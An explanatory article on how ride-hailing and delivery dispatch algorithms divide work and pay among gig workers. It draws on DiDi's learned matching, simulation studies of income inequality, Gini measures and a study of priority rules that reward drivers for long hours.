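# Fairness among gig workers under algorithmic task dispatch

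## How dispatch systems assign work and how unequal pay is measured

Algorithmic task dispatch is the automated assignment of jobs to workers on ride-hailing and delivery platforms such as Uber, Lyft, DiDi and DoorDash. Within seconds of a request for a ride or a meal, software picks the driver or courier who will get the offer. Most of these workers are paid by the job, so a courier who gets no offers all afternoon earns nothing in that time. Platforms generally design dispatch to maximize a total, such as completed orders or profit. The same total can result from very different divisions of jobs among workers, so two people who work the same number of hours in a week can earn very different incomes. The size of these gaps, and whether they count as unfair, depend on the details of the software and on the measure used.

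### Matching in batches

Early dispatch systems used simple rules. DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, broadcast each order to every available driver within a fixed radius and gave it to the first who accepted. Uber sent the closest free car, which can increase the total wait when two riders ask at nearly the same moment. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, a page for the general public, gives an example in which the first rider gets a car two minutes away and the second is left with one nine minutes away, for a total wait of eleven minutes. If the system holds both requests for a few seconds and considers them together, each rider can have a car in four minutes, and the total falls to eight.

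In batch matching, the system collects the open orders and free drivers every few seconds, removes impossible pairs (such as those where the driver is too far away), and scores each remaining pair. A matching algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each order and each driver at most once. DiDi uses the Hungarian algorithm, a decades-old operations research method that finds the best set without trying every combination.

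The assignments then depend on how the system scores each pair of driver and order. DiDi's basic system gave higher scores to pairs with shorter pickup distances. In *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2020) explain why it didn't score pairs by fare, which seems the natural choice for a company that wants revenue. When orders outnumber drivers, scoring by fare sends the available drivers to the most expensive orders, however long the drive to the pickup, and passengers who want short trips wait through one batch after another.

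### A learned value for each place and hour

A batch lasts a few seconds, but the effects of a match can last much longer. For example, a driver who takes a passenger to a quiet suburb may wait there an hour for the next one. To include these later effects in the score, DiDi used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward to make sequences of decisions with delayed effects. The software uses records of past trips to learn a value function, which estimates how much a driver in a given place at a given hour can expect to earn over the rest of the day. Qin and colleagues found that in one large Chinese city, values were higher in the suburbs before the morning rush, when commuters head for the centre, and higher in the centre before the evening rush.

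Suppose a driver is in an area where expected earnings for the rest of the day are 50. One order pays 10 and ends in an area where expected earnings are 30. Another pays 8 and ends where they are 55. The first order scores 10 + 30 − 50 = −10 and the second scores 8 + 55 − 50 = 13, so the order with the lower fare gets the higher score.

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a later version, which DiDi put in charge of dispatch in a major city outside China at the end of 2021. It keeps a table with one value for each location and corrects the table as orders come in. When a driver at location $s$ gets an order with fare $r$ and destination $s'$, the entry for $s$ changes as follows:

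$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\,p\,(r + \gamma V(s')) + (1-p)\,\gamma V(s) - V(s)\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the trip goes through, $\alpha$ sets how far a single order can move the table entry, and $\gamma$ discounts later income. If a cancellation is likely, the fare hardly affects the entry. To score a pair, the system combines the fare, the change in value $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$, and a penalty for problems such as a long pickup, all on a common scale, and multiplies the result by $p$. In one city, tuning in a simulator gave the fare 43% of the weight shared between fare and value at the start of the day and less than 1% at the end, because the table needs some hours of orders before its values are reliable.

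The Hungarian algorithm assigns workers to jobs using these scores every two seconds, and the table updates every ten. The learned part makes no assignments itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as controlling one term in the objective of an optimiser the platform already trusted.

The score doesn't include what a driver has earned so far. Qin and colleagues claim it still improves fairness, because subtracting $V(s)$ favours the driver in the worse location when drivers outnumber orders. But drivers in worse locations aren't necessarily poorly paid. A driver who has just finished a lucrative airport trip in a suburb with few orders gets the same preference as one who has waited there for two hours.

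### What DiDi's test measured

Two dispatch systems cannot run at the same time in one city because they would draw on the same drivers. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues therefore alternated between the new system and a standard, short-sighted one every three hours for two weeks in five cities. Total driver income was 1.342% higher under the new system, with each city weighted by its number of calls. Results by city ranged from a loss of 0.739% to a gain of 1.977%. Two large markets raise the weighted average, and the unweighted mean is about 0.58%. Rawat attributes the modest gain to the strength of DiDi's existing matching.

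Drivers as a group gained a little. But a DiDi driver gets a fixed percentage of the price, so total driver income is proportional to turnover. (Personalised pay, where two workers may see different sums for the same job, weakens even that link.) Neither a total nor an average shows how income is divided among drivers. If 1,000 drivers each earn 100, a 1.342% rise in the average could mean that each now earns 101.34, or that 500 earn 150 and the other 500 earn about 52.70. The design of the test makes the division harder to measure, because a driver who worked a full day worked under both systems, so their weekly income cannot be attributed to the new one alone.

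Newer systems have changed how drivers and trips are matched more than how results are measured. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced prediction, scoring and matching at DiDi with one model that directly produces the whole set of pairs. In 14 days of live tests in three cities, driver income rose by 2.99% and the total value of trips by 2.97%. The two increases would be expected to be similar if drivers get a fixed share. The results include no breakdown by driver. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) reports that Lyft also uses a learned estimate of drivers' future earnings in matching, and that this method, rolled out globally in 2021, brings in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

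DoorDash, the American delivery company, uses learning more narrowly, to adjust the weight that its existing optimiser puts on fast delivery. Wu, Hou and Xie (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, describe a system that multiplies this weight by one of five values between 0.8 and 1.2, chosen for each store every 20 seconds. At a low weight, the optimiser more readily gives one courier several orders to carry together. Over two weeks, the share of orders that travelled together rose by half a percentage point, and couriers' active time per delivery fell by a little over a second. Wu and colleagues do not report courier pay as an outcome.

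### Two drivers and four orders

A pay gap can arise without anyone intending it. In a small example, four orders, each worth 10, arrive one after another. Driver A is always 1 km from the pickup and driver B always 3 km, and each kilometre to the pickup costs 1. An order therefore yields 9 if A takes it and 7 if B does.

A dispatcher that maximises the total sends A every time and reaches 4 × 9 = 36. A collects 40 in fares, while B, who was logged in just as long, collects nothing. If the dispatcher alternates instead, the total is 9 + 7 + 9 + 7 = 32 and each driver collects 20. The average income is 20 under both rules. Rules that send B only occasionally fall between these two results on a trade-off curve of profit against equality. Batching doesn't change the maximising dispatcher's choices, because each batch holds one order and two drivers, and B loses all four orders by the same two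 kilometres.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

Measures of such a gap usually start from the Lorenz curve. The curve ranks workers from lowest to highest income and shows the share of all income earned by each fraction of the workforce, counted from the bottom. If incomes are equal, the bottom 10% earn 10%, the bottom half earn half, and the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the incomes, the further the curve falls below that diagonal.

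The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. When A earns 40 and B earns 0, the curve runs flat along the bottom to the halfway point, because the poorer half of the workforce earns nothing, and then climbs straight to the top right corner. The area under it is a triangle with base 0.5 and height 1, which is 0.25. The area under the diagonal is 0.5. So

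$$G = \frac{0.5 - 0.25}{0.5} = 0.5.$$

When both earn 20, the curve is the diagonal and $G = 0$.

Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) gives a second reading of the same number: the expected gap between two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average income. With $n$ workers, incomes $x_i$ and an average of $\bar{x}$, this is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}},$$

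which for incomes of 40 and 0 is 80/160, again 0.5. That is the highest value two people can reach, since the maximum is $1 - 1/n$ and approaches 1 only in large groups. Textbooks differ on this point. CORE Econ's *Measuring economic inequality* averages only over pairs of different people, and by that convention the same two drivers would score 1. For a fleet of a thousand the two versions differ by a tenth of a percent.

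Halving every income leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. It stays at 0.5 if A's income falls from 40 to 20 and B still earns 0, and at 0 if both incomes fall from 20 to 10. Bokányi and Hannak (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, consider this independence from the average an advantage because it lets them compare simulated fleets that earn different amounts. They also compare their results with the 0.2 to 0.4 typical of countries. The property is useful for these comparisons, but it also means that a platform could halve all pay without changing its Gini coefficient.

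The Gini coefficient also does not show where in the ranking the inequality lies. A group of four workers who earn 4, 12, 12 and 12 has the same average (10) and Gini coefficient (0.15) as a group who earn 8, 8, 8 and 16. The variance, another common measure of spread, is also the same, but the worst-paid worker in the second group earns twice as much as the worst-paid worker in the first. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) addresses this by reporting the lowest income of any driver separately from the variance.

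### Four standards of fairness

Measuring fairness still requires a standard for what should be equal, or high enough. Research on dispatch uses four such standards, which can conflict.

Equal income is the simplest standard of fairness. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) uses this standard, stating that all drivers should earn similar incomes. It suits a fleet in which everyone works the same shift, but if drivers choose their own hours, someone who logs in for two evenings a week would earn as much as someone who drives full time.

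Equal income per active hour corrects for that. Active hours are all the time a worker is logged in and either available or working, including waiting. A driver who earns 80 in eight active hours, four of them with a passenger in the car, makes 10 an hour. Counting only the hours with a passenger would double that to 20. Platforms and courts have disagreed about which hours to count. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) recount in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that until a Supreme Court case in 2021, Uber's drivers in the United Kingdom counted as working, for the purposes of the minimum wage, only from pickup to drop-off. By that definition, driver B in the example had not worked. The weakness of counting every logged-in hour is that a worker who waits where there are few orders earns the same claim to income as one who goes where the customers are.

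A guaranteed minimum sets a floor for each worker, usually an hourly one, without comparing workers to one another. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) names the United States, China and Brazil among the countries with such rules. The reason it gives for them is that platforms often advertise $25 to $35 an hour, while estimates of drivers' net earnings range from $5.72 to $10.46. A platform can also set a floor voluntarily, as Lyft did with the earnings guarantee that *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examines. One proposal, which *A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms* (2026) credits to Iyengar and Singal, sets the floor in jobs rather than money, guaranteeing each worker a minimum number of expected future jobs.

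Max-min fairness means making the worst-off worker as well off as possible. Economists often call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. For workers on fixed pay, the equivalent is to make the largest burden on any worker as small as possible. *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders* (2025), for example, looks for ways to divide deliveries so that no courier bears a greater burden than under a nearly equal split.

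Suppose worker C is active for eight hours and worker D for four, and the dispatcher can choose among four plans. The plans have different totals because some send workers on longer pickups and complete fewer orders. The guaranteed minimum is 10 per active hour.

| Plan | C earns | D earns | C per hour | D per hour | Total | Standard that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 60 | 7.50 | 15.00 | 120 | Equal income |
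| Q | 72 | 36 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 108 | Equal income per active hour |
| R | 130 | 40 | 16.25 | 10.00 | 170 | Guaranteed minimum |
| S | 90 | 65 | 11.25 | 16.25 | 155 | Max-min |

Plans R and S both meet the floor. A platform that wants the largest total and is constrained only by the floor will choose R, although C then earns more than three times as much as D. S is best under max-min, because its lower income is 65, compared with at most 60 under any other plan. Under strict equality, P ranks above S, even though both workers earn more under S. The Gini coefficient does not settle which plan is fairest, because the result depends on which measure of pay is used. It is 0 for P and 0.17 for Q when computed on incomes, but 0.17 for P and 0 for Q when computed on income per active hour.

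A standard's effect also depends on where in the system it is applied. *A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms* proposes a Rawlsian criterion for workers' compensation, but only as a tie-break among options that give the platform the same payoff. This tie-break never lowers the platform's payoff, but in dispatch it would leave driver B with nothing, because 36 and 32 do not tie.

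## A simulated city in which identical drivers earn different amounts

In the example of drivers A and B, the pay gap came from assuming that B was always farther from the pickup. Real drivers move around, and one who is badly placed at noon may be well placed an hour later. Bokányi and Hannák (2020), in *Understanding Inequalities in Ride-Hailing Services Through Simulations*, measured how large the gaps become when everyone moves. In their simulated city, first released in 2019, all drivers have the same skill and work the same 40-hour week.

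### The city and its two controls

The city is a square grid of 100-metre blocks. Cars travel at a constant 10 metres per second, so each crosses one block in a ten-second step, and a working week is 14,400 steps. Requests appear at random, mostly near the centre. At every step the software goes through the open requests from oldest to newest and gives each one the nearest free car within 1 km. Passengers who have no car after five minutes give up. Drivers differ only in their location, and after each drop-off they wait on the spot for the next job. They earn $2 a trip plus $1 per kilometre, in line with UberX fares in Boston, and pay for their own fuel.

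Bokányi and Hannák vary two quantities. One is the density $d$, the number of cars per square kilometre. The other is the demand-to-supply ratio $R$, which divides the distance that passengers want to travel by the distance that the cars could drive in the same time:

$$R = \frac{\lambda\, l}{T v}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of requests per second, $l$ the average trip length, $T$ the number of cars and $v$ their speed. For example, 100 cars driving at 10 metres per second can cover 1,000 metres each second. If a request for a 2 km trip arrives every five seconds, the requested trips add up to 400 metres of driving per second, and $R$ is 0.4. The fleet cannot serve all requests at $R = 1$, because cars also have to drive empty to each pickup. In the simulation, the fleet reached its limit at an $R$ of about 0.78.

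In New York taxi records for each hour of 2013, density ranged from 2 to 15 cars per square kilometre and $R$ from 0.2 to 0.75. Bokányi and Hannák simulated a wider range, with densities from 3 to 30 and $R$ from 0.1 to 1, to include cities such as Barcelona that have more taxis for their size.

### More cars, wider gaps

Average income depended almost entirely on demand. When $R$ doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, average weekly income also doubled, from about $4,700 to $9,400, at all three densities tested. A tenfold increase in density, with demand rising in proportion, changed the average by only 3%. The dollar amounts are too large for the stated fares. A driver who has a passenger for 60% of a 40-hour week covers 864 km with passengers, which would bring in $864 plus $2 a trip. Bokányi and Hannák warn that only the relative values matter.

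Density had a much larger effect on inequality. At the lowest demand, the Gini coefficient was 0.18 with 5 cars per square kilometre, 0.32 with 15 and 0.45 with 25. The last figure is above the typical range for whole countries, where people have different jobs, skills and hours. However, national figures usually cover a year, while the simulated figure covers a single week, which leaves less time for good and bad luck to cancel out. At $R = 0.6$, drivers earned almost the same amount, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.01 at all three densities.

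Drivers earn different amounts because each job goes to the nearest free car. A driver 800 metres from a pickup gets the job only if no free car is closer. A circle of that radius covers about 2 square kilometres, which would hold around 10 cars at a density of 5 per square kilometre and around 50 at a density of 25. The denser city also has five times as many requests, so there is as much work per driver as in the sparser one, but more of it goes to drivers near the centre. Drivers on the outskirts rarely get a job because other cars "stand in their way", as Bokányi and Hannák put it. When demand is high, most of the closer cars are busy, so requests reach the drivers farther out.

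Ashkrof, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *The implications of drivers’ ride acceptance decisions*, a later simulation on Amsterdam's street network. They modelled eight hours with 10,000 requests and between 100 and 1,000 drivers, again matching each passenger to the closest free car. About 400 drivers were enough to serve every request. Around that point the spread of drivers' revenue rose sharply, and average revenue kept falling as more drivers joined. Because demand was fixed, each added driver both raised the density and lowered the demand-to-supply ratio, and both changes widen the earnings gaps in the grid city.

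### One-way flows and stranded drivers

In the basic version of the city, trips start and end in the same areas. In New York's taxi records, however, passengers travel into Manhattan's business districts at 8 a.m., and at 7 p.m. they travel out. Bokányi and Hannák therefore added two layouts with a one-way flow. Under outward flow, pickups cluster tightly around the centre and drop-offs are spread about twice as widely, while under inward flow the two patterns are swapped.

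Average income fell in both cases, and inequality rose. Under inward flow, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.76 at low demand to 0.07 at $R = 0.6$, probably because cars gather in the centre, where most sit idle until there is enough demand to use them all. Under outward flow, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.38 over the same range. Each trip carries a car away from the area where the next request will appear, and the software cannot offer a job to a driver more than 1 km from the pickups, however many passengers are waiting.

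Stranded drivers could drive back, so Bokányi and Hannák tested a version in which all drivers cruised towards the centre between jobs instead of waiting where they were. Under outward flow, average income nearly tripled and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The direction of the Gini change is more reliable than its size, because the starting value of 0.22 doesn't match the 0.38 to 0.45 that the paper gives elsewhere for the same layout. Cruising also made incomes more equal under inward flow.

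In the layouts without a one-way flow, however, cruising made incomes less equal and left the average unchanged. Drop-offs there already spread the waiting cars in the same pattern as the requests, and cruising probably crowds them together. So the better strategy depends on which way passengers are moving across the whole city at that hour. The platform has this information, but drivers mostly have to guess from past experience.

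### Nearest, random and poorest

Bokányi and Hannák then changed the dispatch rule itself. All three rules they compared start from the free cars within 1 km of the passenger:

- The nearest rule sends the closest car.
- The random rule picks any car in the pool with equal probability, as a baseline for fair treatment.
- The poorest rule sends the driver who has earned the least so far.

They ran the comparison at a density of 15 and $R = 0.4$, with drivers waiting in place. The poorest rule gave more equal incomes than the nearest rule in every layout, and more equal incomes than the random rule in the layouts without a one-way flow. This makes sense because random assignment gives every driver in the pool the same chance, regardless of how little they have earned so far.

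Under outward flow, the poorest rule raised average income even though it sends cars on longer pickups. Suppose car X is 100 metres from a passenger in the centre, and car Y, whose driver has earned little, is 900 metres away on the edge of town. The nearest rule sends X, which leaves for the suburbs. If the next request comes from a spot 1.2 km from Y, no car is in range and the passenger may give up. The poorest rule sends Y to the first passenger and keeps X in the centre for the second, so the platform completes two trips instead of one, but the first passenger waits 90 seconds instead of 10.

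The result depends heavily on the 1 km limit, which Bokányi and Hannák call arbitrary. A larger pool would include more low-earning drivers but also mean longer empty drives and more lost income. With the limit at 1 km, driver B from the earlier example, who is always 3 km from the pickup, would still earn nothing. If drivers chose their own hours, the rule would also favour whoever had just logged in.

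### Whether luck evens out

A driver who is unlucky this week may be lucky the next, and Bokányi and Hannák accept that the gaps in their model would disappear in the long run, although this could take a considerable time. If each week's luck were independent of the last, the Gini coefficient would shrink roughly with the square root of the number of weeks, so a value of 0.32 after one week would fall to about 0.16 after four weeks and 0.04 after a year. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (2024) argues that drivers care more about long-term earnings, and proposes a dispatch system that predicts coming requests to keep incomes fair over longer periods.

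Bokányi and Hannák have two replies. The simpler one is that even if luck evens out eventually, drivers have regular fees and payments to meet, so they work towards daily and weekly targets. A driver who falls short may work unsafe amounts of overtime, or quit before their luck evens out.

Bokányi and Hannák also reply that early gaps can grow through feedback. A driver with a poor start may work different hours or get different ratings, which then affect later income. The simulation doesn't model these effects, so they rely on other research for this point.

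*Evolution of Labour Supply in Ridesourcing* (de Ruijter, Cats and colleagues, 2021) simulates 200 days in a city with 1,000 potential drivers. They all have the same reservation wage (the lowest pay for which a person will accept a job), set at €80 a day. Once registered with the platform, they decide each day whether to work, based largely on their own past earnings. By the end, about 145 drivers worked on a typical day and earned €78 on average, with a standard deviation of about €21. Day-to-day luck alone could produce that spread. However, the registered drivers as a group expected only about €72, less than those at work were earning, because drivers with a run of bad days had come to expect little and stayed at home. They therefore rarely got the chance to find out that they had only been unlucky. This feedback makes the effects of bad luck last longer, even though the dispatch software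 treats all drivers alike.

### Surge pricing, planned dispatch and refusals

The grid city has no surge pricing, the temporary rise in fares where requests outnumber cars. Bokányi and Hannák left it out because surges are short compared with a working week, and because its main effects, fewer requests and more drivers, fall within the range of conditions they had already simulated. This reasoning doesn't account for the extra money that goes to drivers who happen to be in the right zone. In the Amsterdam simulation, surge pricing raised average profit by about 100% with 100 drivers and about 30% with 300, and profits varied more between drivers. Ashkrof and colleagues conclude that it reinforces income inequality. The wider spread is weak evidence for this, because the spread in euros would also grow if every driver's profit rose by the same percentage. Still, surges occurred only when drivers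 were scarce, which is where the grid city shows almost no inequality, so its figure of 0.01 is probably too low for a platform that uses surge pricing.

The grid city also has no batch matching or value function. A system like DiDi's, which gives some preference to cars in places with poor prospects, might get stranded drivers working again sooner. But planning ahead doesn't remove the income gaps by itself. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing*, used DiDi data from the Chinese city of Chengdu to plan a whole morning's trips for the highest total revenue. They compared only drivers who had started in the same place at the same time. With 6,655 drivers, the standard deviation of income within these groups was 11% of average income. It rose to 17% when the fleet doubled and to 24% when it doubled again. In one case, two drivers set out from the same residential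 district. One made 6.76 from a trip to a distant railway station and back into town, while the other made 3.71 from short local trips.

The reason differs from the one in the grid city. A small fleet can take only the best orders, which all pay well, while a larger fleet also has to take poor ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that a larger fleet doesn't always widen the relative spread. Suppose there are five orders worth between 6 and 10 and 45 worth 2 each. The relative spread is then 78% with 25 drivers but 71% with 50, because by then nearly everyone earns the same low amount.

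Simulated drivers in the grid city accept every job, which real drivers often don't. When Ashkrof and colleagues allowed drivers to refuse jobs, incomes became more unequal than when drivers had to accept everything, provided there were enough drivers to serve all requests. An earlier and much smaller simulation, described in Ghasemi, Ashkrof and Kucharski's *Ride Acceptance Behaviour Investigation of Ride-sourcing Drivers Through Agent-based Simulation* (2023), covered 20 drivers and 500 travellers in the Dutch city of Delft over five hours. Drivers who chose their rides, mainly by pickup time, had more equal incomes than drivers who refused just as often but at random. The two findings are compatible because refusals widen the income gaps and random refusals widen them more. Average income across the Delft fleet stayed the same however many drivers chose carefully, so those drivers gained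 at the expense of the others.

This is hard to check against real incomes because cities that publish trip records remove the drivers' identities. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) instead assigns real, anonymous trips from Chicago to simulated drivers to build plausible working days. It finds groups of drivers with distinct earnings and attributes the gaps to matching rules or regional differences in fares. The trips and fares are real, but the study's own algorithm assigns the trips to drivers, so some of the inequality it finds may come from that algorithm and not from the platforms.

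## A ride-hailing platform that favours drivers with long hours

In the grid city, drivers earned different amounts by chance. A platform can also create a gap on purpose through preferential assignment, which gives some workers priority for jobs because of their past schedule or behaviour. In *Driving the Drivers*, Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024) studied this practice at a large ride-hailing company in Asia, which they call Platform X for confidentiality. Their records came from a city's transport bureau and, unlike Chicago's public records, show which trips each driver made. Chen (2026) still lists the study as a working paper for which a journal has requested revisions, so its figures could change.

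### Points for hours

Platform X usually offers a request to drivers within about 3 km of the passenger, giving priority to those with higher scores. Drivers collect points for each hour they spend carrying passengers, and more points in "incentivised" hours. In this city in 2018, those hours were 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. and from 7 p.m. onwards. The score is the sum of the past thirty days' points, so a driver who takes two weeks off returns with a much lower score.

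The app shows drivers the formula, their current score and their rank in the city, along with a note that a higher score brings higher priority.

The score doesn't change the pay per trip, because all drivers have the same fare schedule and receive 79.1% of the fare. It changes how many trips a driver gets and how long the driver waits between them. In an average hour, a driver spent 31 minutes with passengers, 11 on the way to pickups and 19 waiting for orders, so waiting times could differ substantially between drivers.

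### An 8% gap in hourly earnings

The records cover every completed trip in December 2018 in a city of about 11 million people. Chen and colleagues used the weekday trips of Platform X's 40,104 drivers, which add up to 4.2 million driver-hours. Platform X had more than 90% of the market, and about 1% of drivers used more than one platform on any given day.

The records don't include the scores, so the study sorts drivers by schedule. The paper calls drivers "high-performing" if they worked at least two incentivised hours in a row on 8 or more of the month's 21 weekdays, although the label has nothing to do with the quality of their work. The conference slides by Chen, Luo and Yuan for *Driving the Drivers* use the clearer names "high-score" and "low-score". High-score drivers were 59% of the total and averaged 159 hours of work that month, while low-score drivers averaged 26.

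High-score drivers earned 50.4 an hour and low-score drivers 46.5, in a local currency worth about 16 US cents. The gap stayed at about 8% when Chen and colleagues compared drivers who worked in the same hour of the same day and in the same districts. It had three sources:

- High-score drivers got 7.1% more orders per hour.
- They spent 10.5% less time waiting for orders, a saving of about two minutes an hour.
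- Their passengers cancelled slightly less often.

The third source can't explain much. Passengers cancelled 8.2% of low-score drivers' orders, and the rate for high-score drivers was only 0.23 percentage points lower, or about one fewer cancellation per 430 orders.

When drivers worked mattered more for their hourly earnings than how long they worked. Drivers at the upper quartile of monthly hours (172) earned less than 1% more per hour than those at the lower quartile (27). Drivers at the upper quartile for the share of their hours spent in incentivised periods (72%) earned 6.4% more per hour than those at the lower quartile (55%).

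Chen and colleagues also reconstructed each driver's score from the first three weeks of the month and compared it with earnings in the last week. The difference in scores between the two groups corresponded to 3.7 an hour in earnings, nearly the whole gap.

### Location, cancellations and speed

High-score drivers' advantage does not seem to come from knowing better places to work. Both groups picked up passengers in the city's eight districts in nearly the same proportions. In a finer test, reported in the slides by Chen and colleagues, comparing drivers within the same square kilometre and quarter of an hour only reduced the gap from 3.85 to 3.72.

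Experienced drivers do not seem to earn more by turning down bad orders. Platform X makes it very hard to cancel an order, and high-score drivers cancelled 18% less often than low-score drivers. They drove only 0.5% faster, which could add at most 0.24 an hour to their earnings.

Drivers could still differ in ways that the records don't show, so Chen and colleagues used changes in rainfall and air quality in drivers' home towns. Bad farming conditions may lead people to move to the city and drive full time, but shouldn't affect which orders they get there. The gap was larger with this method, between 5.6 and 9.8 an hour depending on the controls. That supports the direction of the effect, but the range is too wide to say much about its size.

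The study's method of counting hours may also inflate the 8%. A driver who works at least ten minutes of a daytime hour counts as working the whole hour, so someone who logs in at 7:40 appears to have spent the first forty minutes waiting. Low-score drivers work shorter shifts, so a larger share of their hours are the first or last of a shift. When Chen and colleagues kept only drivers who had also been active in the previous hour, the gap fell from 3.85 to 2.74.

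### Morning orders as payment for night work

The rule benefits the platform because priority in one hour can persuade a driver to work in another. Chen and colleagues show how with a two-period example, whose quantities are multiplied by 100 here.

Suppose drivers have nothing better to do in the morning and will work for any pay. At night they would rather be at home, and each extra 1 in pay brings out another 100 drivers. In both periods, 1,000 passengers would ride if the fare were zero, and each extra 1 on the fare reduces that number by 100. The platform keeps half of every fare, and each driver makes one trip per period.

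Without priority, the platform's best morning fare is 5. It serves 500 passengers, each driver earns 2.50, and many more drivers would like the work. At night, a fare of 5 would also attract 500 passengers, but only 250 drivers would work for 2.50. The platform therefore raises the night fare to 6.67, at which 333 drivers serve 333 passengers.

Now the platform promises the morning orders to drivers who also work at night. A driver who wants at least 5 to work at night earns 2.50 then and 2.50 in the morning, which is just enough. 500 drivers work at a night fare of 5, and 500 passengers get a ride.

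The platform's profit rises by 6%. Passengers are also better off, because the night fare is lower and more of them can travel. Driver surplus, which is pay minus the least that drivers would have accepted, falls by 31%. The platform rewards night work with priority for morning orders, which it had to give to somebody anyway. This works only if more drivers want to work in the morning than there are orders for, because otherwise nobody would give up a night at home for priority.

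Surge pricing can't do this, because it attracts drivers to an hour by raising pay in that same hour, and the higher fare drives passengers away. But a platform can use both. If surge pricing already charges each passenger the most they would pay, adding priority raises profit in the example by a further 15% and cuts driver surplus by 26%.

Chen and colleagues then fitted a fuller model to the city's data. Drivers' estimated reservation wages ranged from about 25 an hour in the morning to 68 late at night. Starting work after a break cost a further 124, about two and a half hours' pay, which helps explain why drivers work long stretches once they start. In the model, removing priority without changing fares left a severe shortage of drivers at 1 and 2 p.m. But the platform had not been paying high-score drivers much extra at that time. Their advantage was large between 5 and 8 a.m., when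 drivers were easier to find.

Buchholz (2024), in a discussion of *Driving the Drivers*, points out that a platform could get the same result in this model by taking a smaller commission from high-score drivers. He suggests that a platform might use priority instead because it is less visible than a difference in pay, may tie drivers more strongly to a schedule, and lets the platform send its preferred drivers to its best passengers.

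### A simulated end to priority

Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if Platform X had to assign orders at random among nearby drivers, first with fares held fixed and then with the platform free to change them.

| Change after the rule ends | Fares fixed | Fares adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Platform revenue | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Passenger surplus | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Driver surplus, all drivers | +0.14% | +0.49% |
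| High-score drivers who keep their schedule | −0.63% | −0.16% |
| Low-score drivers | +0.69% | +0.99% |
| Drivers who switch to a flexible schedule | +3.51% | +3.81% |
| Total surplus | −7.16% | −0.64% |

With fares fixed, too few drivers work in most hours, and the platform loses the trips they would have made. If it can adjust fares, it raises them by 7.79% on average, which brings some drivers back and recovers most of the lost revenue. The share of drivers on high-score schedules still falls by about 10 percentage points. The drivers who leave those schedules gain most, because they had been working at times they disliked to keep their priority.

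Passengers lose 1.42% of their surplus, which is the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay. In the model, this surplus is more than five times their total spending, so the loss equals about 7.6% of what they spend on rides, close to the fare increase of nearly 8%. The ratio of surplus to spending depends on how strongly demand responds to fares, which the study estimates very imprecisely. A 1% higher fare reduces demand by 1.19%, with a standard error of 0.55.

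The percentages for drivers measure the value of a driver's whole day, including time spent on other things, so they are much smaller than the changes in pay. Average hourly pay is about 7% lower with the rule than without it. High-score drivers lose little when the rule ends because higher fares make up for most of what they had gained from priority.

The simulation probably understates how restrictive the rule is, because drivers in the model choose at the start of each day whether to commit to a high-score schedule. Under the real rule, priority depends on thirty days of work, so a driver who loses it after being ill for two weeks cannot regain it on the first day back.

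The effects on women, older drivers and migrants are less certain, because Chen and colleagues did not simulate these groups directly. They divided drivers by preferred working hours, then looked at who tends to work those hours.

Migrants (drivers without local household registration) are 69% of high-score drivers and 53% of low-score drivers. The paper predicts that they would lose if priority for long hours were abolished, since many would work those hours anyway. It predicts the same for women and older drivers on high-score schedules, who more often work at midday. With fares fixed, drivers who prefer midday lose 0.36% and those who prefer the early night lose 0.22%. Once fares adjust, the midday group loses only 0.02% and the early-night group gains 0.08%.

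It is unclear whether women as a whole gain or lose. They make up only 2.7% of drivers and are more common among low-score drivers, who gain. The evidence on age is weak, because high-score drivers who work only days are on average less than two years older than those who work only nights.

### Reward for commitment or penalty on flexibility

One can see the 8% gap as a reward for commitment. High-score drivers work at hours that others avoid, and many employers pay extra for night shifts for the same reason. Every driver can see the formula and decide whether the points are worth it. Passengers pay lower fares, and in the model the rule slightly increases total surplus.

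Chen and colleagues describe the gap as a flexibility penalty. In many ordinary jobs, people who can't work long or fixed hours earn less per hour, which the economist Claudia Goldin has used to explain the gender pay gap. On Platform X, two equally good drivers can wait on the same street at 8 a.m. and earn different amounts in the next hour because one of them worked more nights last month. Work paid by the job had seemed to avoid this penalty, because a trip pays the same whoever drives it. The difference in earnings is unfair by the standard of equal income per active hour.

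The penalty also reduces flexibility, one of the main benefits of the work. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Value of Flexible Work* that Uber drivers got more than twice the surplus they would have had under less flexible arrangements.

The figures from Platform X fit a penalty for low-score drivers better than a reward for high-score drivers. Low-score drivers are 41% of the workforce but work about a tenth of the hours. If the platform had spread the same orders evenly over all drivers' hours, every driver would have earned about 50 an hour. High-score drivers earned 0.4 more than that, a bonus of less than 1%, while low-score drivers earned 3.5 less, a loss of 7%. This calculation leaves out the extra trips that the rule makes possible by getting drivers to work at unpopular times. The simulation includes those trips, and average pay is still lower with the rule.

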